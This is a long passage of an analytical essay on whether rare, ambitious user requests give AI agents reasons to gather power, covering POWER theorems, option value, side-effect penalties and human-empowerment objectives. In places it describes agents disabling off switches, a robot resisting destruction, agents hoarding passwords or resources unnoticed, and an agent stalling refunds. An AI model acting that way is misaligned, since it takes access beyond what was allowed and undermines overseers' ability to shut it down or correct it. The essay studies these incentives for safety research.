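Training reward is a third scale. Suppose a developer trains an agent on separate tasks and scores each attempt 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. An ambitious task then counts no more than any other, so the total weight of ambitious tasks depends only on how often the developer includes them. A developer who wants a more capable system may well include hard tasks much more often than users request them. If a tenth of the training tasks need 10,000 units, they provide a tenth of the available reward, even though only one user request in 1,000 is that large.

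So the reply is strong on some scales of benefit, uncertain on a scale of money, and weak on a pass-or-fail scale unless training contains many ambitious tasks. Averaging over the scales doesn't settle the matter, because the result depends on which request is given the same worth on both scales. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to the scale on which worth equals need and 90% to the scale on which all requests are equal. If a small request is worth 1 on both, the largest request has an expected worth of 1,000.9 and provides 48% of the total, which is just enough to make 10,000 units worth holding. If instead the largest request is worth 1 on both, and small ones are worth 1/10,000 on the first scale, the largest provides only 0.1% of the total, even though the probabilities are the same.

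### Tiny chances of enormous value

Philosophers have long disputed whether a very small chance of a very large benefit should ever decide a choice. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) begins with a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 0.999 chance of ten years, then a slightly lower chance of a hundred years, and so on. Each trade looks like an improvement, but after 50,000 of them the chance of getting any extra life is less than one in 10^21.

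Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory has one of three unattractive features. Under a *reckless* theory, an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough benefit is better than any certain benefit. Under a *timid* theory, even a tiny extra risk is sometimes not worth taking, however large the possible gain. Under any other theory, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. Maximising expected value is reckless if value has no upper limit and timid if it has one.

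POWER is therefore timid, because its rewards are bounded. In practice this may make no difference, because the bound can be extremely high. If it is a billion times the worth of a small request, a one-in-a-million request at the bound still adds as much to the average as a thousand small successes that are certain.

Wilkinson defends the view that a tiny chance of enough value can be better than any modest gain that is certain. Many people find this absurd, but Wilkinson cites evidence that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million. Another objection is that maximising expected value gives good results only over a long run of choices, and a person has one short life. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes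 depends on the choices of a great many people, so the long run matters in ethics even if no individual lives through it.

This reply is almost literally true for a widely used AI system. At a million requests a day, a one-in-a-million request arrives about once a day. Such requests are predictable, and preparing for them is no more reckless than a hospital stocking a drug for a rare condition. The philosophical dispute matters for requests so rare that the system will probably never receive one, and for projects that would almost certainly fail even with all the resources the agent could get.

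Ignoring improbable requests doesn't work. Beckstead and Thomas point out that every outcome is improbable if described in enough detail. The same is true of requests, since hardly anyone asks for a particular seat on a particular train on a particular date. They consider a better rule, which ignores the most extreme outcomes up to some total probability. With a threshold just above one in 1,000, an agent in the example where worth equals need would disregard the largest request and hold 100 units instead of 10,000. But they argue that this rule also has implausible consequences. It would also leave an agent unprepared for a request that comes once in every 1,000.

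The debate over fanaticism is still open. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) examines two arguments for extreme bets, one from Beckstead and Thomas and one from Wilkinson. *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (Bottomley and Williamson, 2024) returns to the subject. A case for power-seeking does not depend on how the debate is resolved if it rests on requests that have a realistic chance of arriving.

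### Who provides the resources

An agent has no reason to hold resources for an ambitious request it will never act on, even if the request is valuable. Companies instruct their systems to refuse some requests, and the largest and most dangerous projects are likely to be among them. A refused request adds the same amount to the average whatever the agent holds, so it doesn't affect which level of resources is best. If the agent in the example refuses the one request that needs 10,000 units, it has no reason to hold more than 100.

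Supervision has a similar effect when the supervisor controls the resources. A laboratory that asks an agent to look for a new drug might release computing time in stages, checking the results of each stage before releasing more. Computing time that the agent had gathered beforehand would help only if the laboratory allowed the agent to use it, or if the agent could do so without anyone noticing.

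The person who makes a large request often supplies the resources for it, as the mathematician did when he worked on the Riemann hypothesis using his employer's computers. Holding 10,000 units permanently incurs a cost on every request, but a user who supplies them only when they are needed bears that cost once. The request then has to be worth more than 1 instead of more than 990. This makes ambitious projects much easier to justify and removes the agent's own reason to accumulate resources in advance.

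Many people who want a cure for their illness could never pay for the research, so an agent that took the request literally could benefit from resources the user doesn't have. Whether it should get them depends on what the reward function includes besides the cure. Thorstad gives the example of money, which helps with many goals, yet most people wouldn't rob a bank for it because they also care about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, a patient who asks for a cure would normally object to theft or to dangerous experiments on strangers. If the reward function includes those objections, getting resources in these ways can subtract more value than the resources add. But if it counts only the cure, the large possible benefit makes the agent willing to accept more harm to get what it needs.

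## When does an agent act on the average over requests?

An assistant that already knows it has to buy a train ticket can ignore the average over all requests. So even if rare, ambitious requests account for most of the average value, they affect behaviour only when something acts on that average.

The average over requests can represent an observer's uncertainty about an agent's goal, the agent's own uncertainty about its next request, or the reward that training is meant to increase on average. All three may involve the same probabilities and values, but they lead to different predictions.

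### One set of requests, three predictions

In the earlier example, 990 of the 1,000 requests need 1 unit, 9 need 100 and 1 needs 10,000. Each request is worth the number of units it needs, and holding a unit lowers the agent's payoff by 0.0001 per request.

Turner and colleagues mostly have in mind an observer who doesn't know the agent's reward function. If the agent knows its request, this observer should expect it to hold 1 unit in 99% of cases, 100 units in 0.9% and 10,000 units in 0.1%. If the largest request were worth a billion, the average worth would rise from about 12 to about a million, but the agent would still handle each request as before. The observer therefore needs to know the share of requests for which gaining power helps the agent. That share may be larger than the share of ambitious requests, because resources that are easy to get can be worth taking to make even a small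 request more certain to succeed.

An agent that has to choose its resources before the request arrives does best on average with 10,000 units, so it holds that many whether the request turns out to be for the ticket or the cure. This agent maximises POWER, apart from a constant factor and the reward of the present state.

An agent that doesn't know what it will be asked next has reason to prepare only if its current goal includes fulfilling that request. If its goal covers only the present request, it has no reason to prepare for later ones, even if it will still be running when they arrive. A developer could give it a reason by rewarding it for its ability to do future tasks.

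In training, as when the agent itself is uncertain, one system has to serve every request. But the system reads each request before it acts, so it can hold 1 unit for one user and 10,000 for another. It maximises its average reward by doing what is best for each request separately, and if every task starts afresh, nothing it hoards in one can earn reward in the next. Doubling how often a task appears in training would not change the best behaviour on any task.

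When a system can't tell two requests apart, its training does depend on how common each one is and how much reward it earns. For example, nine in ten users who write "improve our website" might want the spelling corrected, while the tenth wants a complete redesign. If doing the job the user wanted always earns a reward of 1, correcting the spelling earns 0.9 on average and a redesign earns 0.1. If a redesign earns 20 when the user wanted one, its average rises to 2, and training favours redesigning every user's website. A system that could ask which job the user meant would avoid this problem.

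| What the average describes | When the agent learns the request | Units it holds |
|---|---|---|
| An observer's uncertainty | Before choosing its resources | 1, 100 or 10,000, depending on the request |
| The agent's own uncertainty | After choosing its resources | 10,000 for every request |
| Average reward over separate training tasks | Before choosing its resources | 1, 100 or 10,000, if training finds the best policy |

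### Keeping a possibility open

Economists have long studied choices that people must make before they know what they will need. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered wild land that someone can develop now or later but can't restore. If people may learn more about the benefits of preserving the land, they have an extra reason to wait, even if they care only about the average result.

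The same reasoning applies to an agent that has finished an analysis and could delete its working files. Say the freed space is worth 2 to the owner this week and 2 next week, and there is a 30% chance that next week's request will need the files, which would then be worth 10. Deleting them now gives 4. Keeping them for both weeks, whatever happens, gives only 3 on average. But the agent can keep them this week, see the request, and then decide. This gives

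0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4

so the agent should keep the files for now, although it will probably delete them next week.

"Option value" can refer to two different amounts. Traeger (2014) explains in *On option values in environmental and resource economics* that Arrow and Fisher's version is the value of learning, assuming one preserves the option. In the example, it is 4.4 − 3, or 1.4. The version common in the study of investment is the net value of preserving the option, which is 4.4 − 4, or 0.4. The second amount is the relevant one for power-seeking because it is the most the agent would give up to stop someone else from deleting the files now. An option can have a high value in the first sense without giving an agent much reason to defend it.

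The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists three conditions for Arrow and Fisher's value: uncertainty, an irreversible choice and an opportunity to learn. A backup copy of the files would make the choice reversible. Switching off an assistant is also reversible if its operator will restart it for the next customer, because the agent loses only time. In the theorems about shutdown, by contrast, the agent can never leave the shutdown state.

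Irreversibility can also be a reason not to acquire something. The OECD gives investment in fishing fleets as an example of a cost that people can't easily recover. An agent that buys specialised laboratory equipment for a request that may never come has given up money it could have used for a different request. Option value is therefore a clearer reason to keep existing access than to gather new resources. When it does favour gathering, it tends to favour resources with many uses, such as money, over specialised ones.

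Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, examined how people choose between sets of options when they will later pick one item from the set. Someone who knows what they will want gains nothing from joining two sets together, because the joint set is only as good as the better of the two. Kreps instead allowed the joint set to be strictly better than either. An assistant might, for example, prefer access to both a timetable and a map over access to either alone, even if it will use only one. Kreps proved that people with such preferences choose as if they were uncertain about their own future tastes. One can write the value of a set A as

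value of A = Σ pᵢ · max uᵢ(x)

where each uᵢ is a possible future taste, pᵢ is its probability, and the maximum is over the items x in A. POWER has the same form, with reward functions as the tastes and everything the agent could do from a state as the set.

Doubling pᵢ and halving uᵢ leaves the value of every set unchanged. So an observer watching an agent collect options can't tell whether it expects ambitious requests often or gives each of them great weight. But if the agent has a single clear request, knows how to fulfil it, and still goes out of its way to collect options, the observer can conclude that the request doesn't explain its behaviour.

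### How much to hold

Option value gives a reason to hold something in reserve, but the amount depends on the cost of having too much. The standard model concerns a newspaper seller who has to buy papers in the morning before knowing how many customers will come. If demand is D and the seller buys q papers, the average cost is

C(q) = b · E[(D − q)⁺] + h · E[(q − D)⁺]

where b is the cost of each missing paper, h is the cost of each unsold one, and the plus sign means that negative amounts count as zero. *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem* (2024) uses this notation.

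One more paper saves b if somebody wants it and costs h if nobody does. The seller should therefore keep buying until the chance that demand is no more than q reaches

b/(b + h)

*Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem* (2012) calls this rule well known. When demand comes in whole units, the seller buys the smallest amount whose probability of meeting all demand is at least the fraction.

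A teaching note from MIT OpenCourseWare applies the rule to a shop that buys Christmas ornaments for $55 each and sells them for $80 before Christmas or $40 afterward. Each missing ornament costs the shop $25 in lost profit and each leftover costs $15, so the shop should order the smallest number that has at least a 25/40, or 62.5%, chance of meeting all demand. Six ornaments have a 45% chance of being enough and seven have a 75% chance, so it should order seven.

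If there is also a one-in-1,000 chance that somebody wants a million ornaments, average demand rises from 6.6 to about 1,007, but the shop should still order seven. The rule depends only on how often demand exceeds the stock, not by how much.

The table shows the rule's results for the 1,000 requests when h is 1, assuming that an agent with half the units a request needs can do half the job.

| Cost of each missing unit (b) | Share of requests to cover | Units held |
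|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | 1 |
| 99 | 99% | 1 |
| 999 | 99.9% | 100 |
| 9,999 | 99.99% | 10,000 |

With b = 9, an agent with one unit loses an average of 98 per request to shortages, and the largest request causes 92% of that loss. But an agent holding 10,000 units would lose nearly 10,000 per request to idle resources, so it does better by not preparing for the largest request. Even with b = 999, it has no reason to hold more than 100 units. If the largest request needed ten million units instead of 10,000, the first three rows would stay the same.

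The earlier result, in which the same requests justified holding 10,000 units, differs because it used a different penalty for holding each unit. There, meeting each unit of need is worth 1 and holding each unit subtracts 0.0001, so h is 0.0001 and b is 0.9999. The agent should therefore cover 99.99% of requests, as in the last row.

The rule also suggests which resources an agent would hoard. Idle processors are expensive, and somebody else could be using them. The main drawback of keeping an unused password is the security risk to other people. If the agent's goal leaves out that risk, h is close to zero, and the agent has reason to keep passwords for nearly every request it might get, including very unlikely ones.

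### Removing the reason to prepare

An agent has little reason to gather resources in advance if it can get them quickly once it knows the request. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move in one step from either of two states to the other, the two states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. With γ = 0.999 and rewards between 0 and 1, that limit is 0.001. By the same reasoning, if getting the resources takes *n* steps, the agent loses at most 1 − γⁿ by not having them already, or about 0.095 for a hundred steps.

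The limit holds for any mix of requests within the range, even if rare ones dominate the average. But it is a fraction of the largest possible reward. If a typical request is worth one ten-thousandth of the maximum, a loss of 0.001 of the maximum equals ten typical requests. The agent must also be able to count on getting the resources. If it expects its owner to refuse or an emergency to leave no time to ask, it has a reason to gather them beforehand.

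Preparation is also pointless if nothing carries over from one request to the next. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies such a model, in which a person has a new private preference each round. The person acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward that depends only on that round's actions and preference. The assistant can get better at interpreting people over many rounds, but it has no money or computing power to save for later ones.

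A chatbot that starts each conversation with no memory or open accounts comes close to this model. An agent that manages a company's servers for a year does not, because passwords and money it obtains for one job may still be available for the next. How well an agent fits the model depends on what persists between jobs. Deleting its session removes little if the agent has already copied the passwords somewhere else.

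Asking the user is a third way to avoid preparing for everything. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gives an example on the podcast TalkRL. A robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't answer questions. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but all three pies need the same crust. So the robot makes the crust, waits for Alice to come home, asks her, and adds the filling.

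The example comes from *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, a 2020 Cooperative AI workshop paper by Shah, Freire and colleagues, who contrast two designs. In one, a first module works out what the person wants and a second module acts on the result. In the other, called assistance, a single planner assumes that the person knows the true reward function but the planner does not. Asking a question is one of the planner's possible actions, so it can make plans that depend on an answer it doesn't have yet.

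Suppose the right pie is worth 10, a wrong one is worth 0, each filling costs 2, and Alice is equally likely to want any of the three. Buying one filling at random nets about 1.3 on average. Buying all three in advance nets 4, and asking Alice first and then buying one nets 8. The robot has reason to stock all three only if the shops will be shut when Alice gets home.

An assistant of this kind also has a reason to ignore remote possibilities. Shah imagines a household robot that asks what time its owner eats dinner, which colour to paint the house, and where to hide if aliens invade from Mars. The answers would all tell it something about the owner's reward function, but an assistant that plans ahead would skip the last question because the answer is unlikely to affect anything it does. For the same reason, it would not buy supplies for an invasion.

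But waiting for an answer gives the robot a reason to keep running, since it can't finish the pie if somebody switches it off before Alice gets home. How far it would go to prevent this depends on what it infers about Alice's wishes. If Alice herself tries to turn it off, a robot that treats her behaviour as evidence of what she wants should conclude that she probably doesn't want the pie.

Uncertainty about a later request can also make an agent more careful. One chapter of Turner's dissertation describes a game in which a person tells an AI system its objective only after it has begun to act. Until then, the system tries to do well on average over a range of plausible objectives. In another chapter, a factory robot breaks expensive equipment because its reward function is wrong, and the correction comes too late to prevent the damage. A robot that expects to receive its objective later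 has a reason to leave the equipment intact, because many of the objectives it might receive would require it.

The number of possible goals doesn't by itself put such an agent in conflict with people. Earlier research on assistance used around ten possible goals or fewer, while the environment in *AssistanceZero* (2025) has about 10^400. In both, the person and the assistant share one reward function, so the assistant keeps options open for that person's benefit. An observer could be just as uncertain about the goal of an agent that doesn't share its user's reward function, but that agent could use the options it keeps open against the user.

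### Counting rare requests

Rare requests can be a concern even if no agent prepares for them and nobody calculates their value. If a system receives a billion requests a day, a one-in-a-million request arrives about 1,000 times a day. If each of these requests gives the agent a good reason to take resources it shouldn't have, and the agent takes them in one case out of a hundred, there will be about ten incidents a day, however much the requests are worth.

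For a request that is worth a million times as much as a typical one, the three ways of measuring its importance look very different:

| Measure | Result for a one-in-a-million request | What it helps to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests | 0.0001% | How often an agent that knows its request has this reason to gain power |
| Share of average worth | About half | How much an agent should prepare in advance, given the cost of resources |
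| Daily count | 1,000 | How many occasions for harm arise |

The count avoids the problem of comparing different people's requests on one scale, but it supports a narrower conclusion. It concerns 1,000 requests and gives no reason to expect power-seeking in the other 999,999,000. The company could also take precautions with those 1,000 specifically. If it could identify 99% of them and required a person to approve each step, about ten a day would get through, causing roughly one incident every ten days. This would do very little about an agent with a general tendency to gain power, because that agent could act on the tendency even while buying a train ticket.

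The remaining incidents might not be independent. Copies of the same model would probably handle all the requests, so a way of getting extra access that works for one copy could work for the others. If the agent keeps that access after the job is done, a rare request can also affect ordinary ones, because the next person who asks for a train ticket gets an agent with more power than anyone meant to give it.

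## What happens when an agent is built to value its ability to do future tasks?

An agent has a reason to prepare for later requests if its goal includes fulfilling them. Researchers have built agents with such goals, mostly to keep the agents from breaking things. They had to specify a distribution over tasks in each agent's objective, so we can see fairly directly from these agents how the choice of tasks changes what an agent does.

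### A reward for later tasks

A robot that gets a reward only for carrying a box across a room has no reason to walk around a vase. Nobody can list everything it should leave alone, which researchers call the side effects problem. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that a broken vase matters because somebody may later want to put flowers in it. Their agent gets an extra reward for how well it could do an unknown next task from the state it is in:

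β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

Here F(i) is the probability of task i, Vᵢ(s) is its optimal value from state s, and β sets the weight given to later tasks. D(s) is 1 once the current task has ended and 1 − γ before then. Each later task gives a reward of 1 for reaching one particular state. If the quickest route to that state takes *n* steps, Vᵢ is γⁿ, and if there is no route, Vᵢ is 0. With γ = 0.99, Vᵢ is about 0.90 for a state ten steps away.

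The sum is very close to formal power. Krakovna and colleagues gave every state the same probability, so their tasks resemble the orbit of "finish and stop", which has one goal for each state that could hold the single reward. An older method, which rewards an agent for being able to return to its starting state, uses the same formula but puts all the weight on one task.

They compared these distributions in gridworlds, small environments where an agent moves one square at a time. In one, the agent has to push a box out of its way, and any push makes the exact starting state unreachable. An agent with the return-to-start reward loses that reward whichever way it pushes, so it takes the shortest route and wedges the box in a corner. An agent with the uniform distribution pushes the box somewhere it can still be moved, because some later tasks require moving it. The coin puzzles also make the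 starting state unreachable, because a coin disappears when the agent collects it.

The table gives the average number of unwanted acts per run. In the sushi column, the unwanted act is taking a dish off a conveyor belt before a person can eat it.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
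| All tasks, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| All tasks with a baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| All tasks with a baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact calculation ran out of memory on the largest puzzle. The neural network could handle it but made more mistakes.

The sushi result is a small case of power-seeking. Once the person eats the dish, no later task involving it is possible, so an agent that values all tasks takes it away. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference and correct it with a *baseline*, a default course of action such as doing nothing. They compare the agent with an imagined second agent that has followed the baseline for the same number of steps, and give the real agent credit for a task only if both could finish it. In a deterministic environment, the credit is the lower of the two agents' values. The person eats the sushi under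 the baseline, so the agent gets no credit for keeping sushi tasks possible by taking it.

The same cap removes the extra reward for gaining power. If an agent would have 1 unit of computing power after doing nothing, acquiring 10,000 units earns it no more credit for later tasks. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in an environment without randomness, no policy earns more of the extra reward than the baseline does. Their proof does not depend on how likely each task is, so a few very ambitious tasks could not change the result. However, the agent could still seek power for its current task. Someone also has to decide what "doing nothing" means for a system already running a company's servers.

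### What realistic tasks would change

Without the baseline, the task distribution matters a great deal. Krakovna and colleagues give an example with two states, in which the agent can let an irreversible change happen or keep preventing it. One later task needs the old state and the other needs the new one. Preventing the change keeps both tasks possible and delays the second by only one step. The agent therefore gains by interfering whenever

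F(old) > (1 − γ) · F(new)

At a discount factor of γ = 0.99, this is true if more than about 1% of later tasks need the old state. A realistic distribution of tasks could remove the incentive to take the sushi, but only if people hardly ever ask for anything that involves the sushi.

The formula also assumes that every task is worth 1. If tasks differ in worth, we have to multiply each task's probability by its worth. A task that needs the old state could then justify interfering even if it came up only once in a million times, provided it was worth more than about 10,000 ordinary tasks.

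Realistic tasks could also weaken the protection the method was meant to provide. Suppose walking around the vase takes two extra steps. At γ = 0.99, the delay reduces the current reward by about 2%, so with β = 1 the agent makes the detour only if more than roughly 2% of later tasks need the vase intact. A uniform distribution over states easily meets this condition if half the states contain an intact vase. But if only one real request in 1,000 needs the vase intact, β has to be above 20 for the agent to make the detour.

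Requests also don't cover everything people care about. Hardly anyone asks an assistant to do something with a smoke alarm, so an agent that valued only its ability to fulfill likely requests would have almost no reason to leave one working. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the task distribution from human feedback, which could include things that people value but never mention in a request.

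### Penalising changes in ability

A slightly earlier method, attainable utility preservation, treats a gain in ability as a cost. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give an agent its main reward function R and a set of auxiliary ones, which are extra goals that it never has to pursue. Qᵢ(s, a) is the optimal value of auxiliary goal i after the agent takes action *a* in state s, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

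R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The fraction measures how much the action changes the agent's ability to achieve the auxiliary goals, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, it penalizes an increase in ability as much as a decrease.

Penalising gains in ability is meant to discourage an agent from preventing its own shutdown. If an agent is about to be switched off, disabling the switch increases its ability to do almost everything. A penalty for losses alone would not discourage this, and in the experiments an agent with that penalty disabled the switch.

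The full method had the best outcome in all five test gridworlds, while an ordinary learning agent pushed a crate into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its off switch. A version without a model of the environment also failed the off-switch test, because it compared actions only one step ahead, when the agent would still have been running whether or not it disabled the switch. In a worked example, the penalty for disabling the switch one step early is 1 instead of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the value of γ used in the experiments.

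The auxiliary goals were random rewards for states, and nobody chose them to protect crates or people. The agents normally had 30, but five were enough to protect the crate. If an agent's ability to achieve each goal varied independently of the others, we would expect it to need an enormous number of random goals before one happened to discourage the damage. Turner and colleagues therefore infer that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together.

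### One random goal in a much larger world

The gridworlds had only dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The paper noted that this kind of penalty needed more research before it could be used in large, changing environments. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested the penalty in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal.

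To create the goal, an agent explored at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then trained on its main task with the penalty. The main reward ignored green cells, so damage to green patterns measured side effects. The table compares the results with those of the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

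| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Main reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey patterns | 28% | Slightly higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A cruder method that penalized every changed cell prevented more damage than the method with the auxiliary goal in two of the three static tasks and did well in the third, but the agent earned less of the main reward in all three. In the task with yellow cells, which change regardless of what the agent does, the agent with this penalty usually wandered and earned no reward.

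So one goal was enough to reduce damage in all four tasks. Turner and colleagues suggest that destroying a pattern lowers the optimal value of many goals, so almost any single goal can be used to detect the loss.

Two other results from the study fit this explanation less well. When the auxiliary goal was a random weighting of the cells in view, without the compression step, the penalty did nothing useful in the red-cell task, although it nearly halved the side effects in the yellow-cell task. So how the random goal was constructed mattered. The agents also did worse with four or eight auxiliary goals than with one, which surprised the team because more goals had helped in the gridworlds. If abilities rise and fall together, extra goals should have made little difference. Errors in learning each goal's values may explain the worse results, but the study didn't establish this.

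### Why small requests are a poor guide to power

Even a strong correlation in these experiments would not settle the question for real requests. The experiments mostly concern damage, and a broken tool or a blocked corridor can interfere with both large and small tasks. Extra resources, however, don't help with tasks the agent can already do. In the earlier example with 1,000 requests, an agent with 1 unit can already fulfil 990 of them, so having 10,000 units instead would make a difference only for the other ten.

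This is a problem for anyone who wants to use realistic requests as the auxiliary goals. Suppose all 1,000 requests are in the set, λ is 0.67 as in the gridworlds, and the agent has one chance to go from 1 unit of resources to 10,000. If every request is worth 1, the agent's total ability rises by 10/990, and the penalty is only 0.007. The agent would take the resources even if they improved its current task by just 1%. But if each request is worth the number of units it needs, the penalty is about 7.4, and taking the resources would almost never be worthwhile.

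Small requests therefore give an agent little reason to gain power, but a penalty based on them also does little to deter an agent that has some other reason. Auxiliary goals that nobody would ask for can work better as a safeguard because some of them need a great deal of power. A distribution of goals can therefore be a good choice for a penalty even if it poorly predicts what users will ask.

Later research has moved away from fixed sets of random goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) allows any scoring function in place of the auxiliary goals and adjusts λ while the system runs, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of bad outcomes.

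### Other people's abilities

All these methods measure what the agent itself could do, which is not always what matters to the people around it. An agent that keeps hold of a shared tool preserves its own options but stops everyone else from using the tool. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by giving the agent an extra reward when it finishes its task, based on how well others can expect to do from the state it leaves behind. It calculates this reward using a probability distribution over the other agents' value functions.

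They offer several ways to combine the values. One is a weighted average, in which more common goals count for more. Another uses only the lowest value among goals with a probability above zero, so a goal that one person in a million has can decide the outcome as easily as a goal that everyone shares. Under this second rule, data about how often people ask for things matters only for showing which requests exist. A third version gives credit for each goal only up to its value at the start, so the agent earns nothing extra for improving on it.

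### Counting the goals people can reach

In the more recent *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) describe a robot whose main objective is people's power. It tries to increase the number of goals people can reach, without guessing which goals they have. The same kind of average that gives an agent a reason to take power for itself gives this robot a reason to hand power to people.

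The measure starts with C(g), the probability that a person would reach goal g if they tried, with a discount for delay. The person's power, in bits, is

log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all possible goals. Someone who can reach any of four goals with certainty has a power of 2 bits. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, so reliable success counts for more than the same total probability spread over several goals. Suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes, while another can choose between two coin tosses, each with two different outcomes. With ζ = 2, the sums are 2 and 4 × ¼ = 1, so the first person has 1 bit of power and the second has none. With ζ = 1, both would have 1 bit.

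In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive this formula from axioms and argue that 2 is a natural value for ζ. With ζ = 2, a person who can choose any of *k* outcomes has log₂ *k* bits, and a person whose outcome is drawn at random from the same *k* has −log₂ *k* bits.

The exponent also gives little weight to long shots. Raising the chance of reaching a goal from 90% to 100% adds 0.19 to the sum, while raising it from 0% to 1% adds only 0.0001. No goal can add more than 1. Heitzig and Potham value this limit because it prevents one person with enormous stakes from outweighing everybody else. But it also means that an important goal, such as curing a disease, can add no more than a trivial one, such as getting a window seat.

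Under one of the axioms, power depends only on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are. The argument for this is that people's goals change, their behaviour can fit more than one set of goals, and a robot that relies on a wrong guess could do harm. Treating goals equally also protects unusual wishes. If nine requests in ten are for train tickets, a robot that weights goals by frequency would choose to secure the ticket over three things the person has seldom asked for, while a robot that counts goals equally would choose the three.

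Treating all goals equally makes the count depend on how finely someone divides them, a problem Thorstad's Dreamland example also showed. If every seat on a train is a separate goal, access to one train can outweigh access to a hospital. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals have many more variations than others and suggest using the states of the robot's world model as the goals. This avoids a separate list, but the count still depends on how detailed the model is. They also describe a compromise in which the robot learns how likely each goal is and uses a weighted sum instead of a plain one. The robot then behaves more like an ordinary assistant as it relies more on what it learns.

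The 2025 paper includes one learning experiment, in a small gridworld where a locked door separates a person from a green square. The robot didn't know that the person wanted to reach the green square, and it treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This is encouraging, but the experiment included only one person, and the robot had nothing to gain by keeping the key.

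The August 2026 paper has no learning experiment, but it works through simple cases in which the robot's behaviour is less reassuring. A robot that does research and shares its results may gain more power than the people it helps, because only the robot can understand some of the results. It may also protect itself. In one calculation, where the robot's help raises a person's power from 90 bits to 100, it leaves its pause button working if the person's chance of pressing it at each step is below about one in 11. But it disables a button that would destroy it unless the person is very unlikely to press it. People would permanently lose the help of a destroyed robot, so even an objective based entirely on human power can favour resisting shutdown.

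### Influence without useful power

Some measures of human power don't protect what people want. An older one, empowerment, measures how much information a person's actions carry about what happens next, without reference to the person's goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example with four goals and three steps. One robot gives the person a board of seven switches that do nothing useful, and another helps the person reach any of the four goals. The person's empowerment is 9 bits with the switchboard and about 3.7 bits with the helpful robot, so a robot that maximised empowerment would choose the switchboard.

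They also study *goal revelation*, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happens. A different problem with this measure is that it can stay high even when the person doesn't get what they want. Suppose a machine has two buttons and delivers the intended result 90% of the time. If someone swaps the wires, an observer who knows about the swap can identify the person's goal just as well as before, but the person never gets what they want. Only the measure based on reaching goals distinguishes the original machine from the rewired one.

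In a simulation of 50,000 random states without either of these traps, the measures were correlated but were often highest in different states. Empowerment and goal revelation were highest in the same state in 57.8% of environments. Goal revelation and a lower bound on it, calculated from the person's power, were highest in the same state in 41.8%.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose using logs of requests to help monitor whether people are losing power as they rely more on AI. If the logs record what people were trying to do and whether they succeeded, one can compare their success rate with the rate expected by chance. The researchers advise against using the result as a training reward, because a system rewarded for a measurement has a reason to distort it.

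A robot that maximises human power has a similar opportunity if it can influence the list of goals, since it could presumably raise its score by favouring goals that are easy to reach. A list that someone else draws up from real requests would be harder to manipulate, but it would omit things people want and never ask an AI system to do. It would also have to include the goals of people who don't use the robot. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint in which an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27% to 56% of the environments tested.

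## Do a trained agent's goals match its users' requests?

The designers of these experimental agents wrote the goals down as formulas. For most AI agents, developers instead train a model on examples and scores, and the model may end up aiming at something that nobody wrote down. Both sides of the debate about realistic requests usually leave out this step and treat the request as the agent's goal.

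Suppose an assistant is trained only on requests for train tickets, and the payment goes through in every example. An agent that aims to get people onto the right train would score perfectly, and so would an agent that aims to complete payments. They would behave differently only in a new situation. If a customer asked for a refund, the first agent would help, while the second would have a reason to stall.

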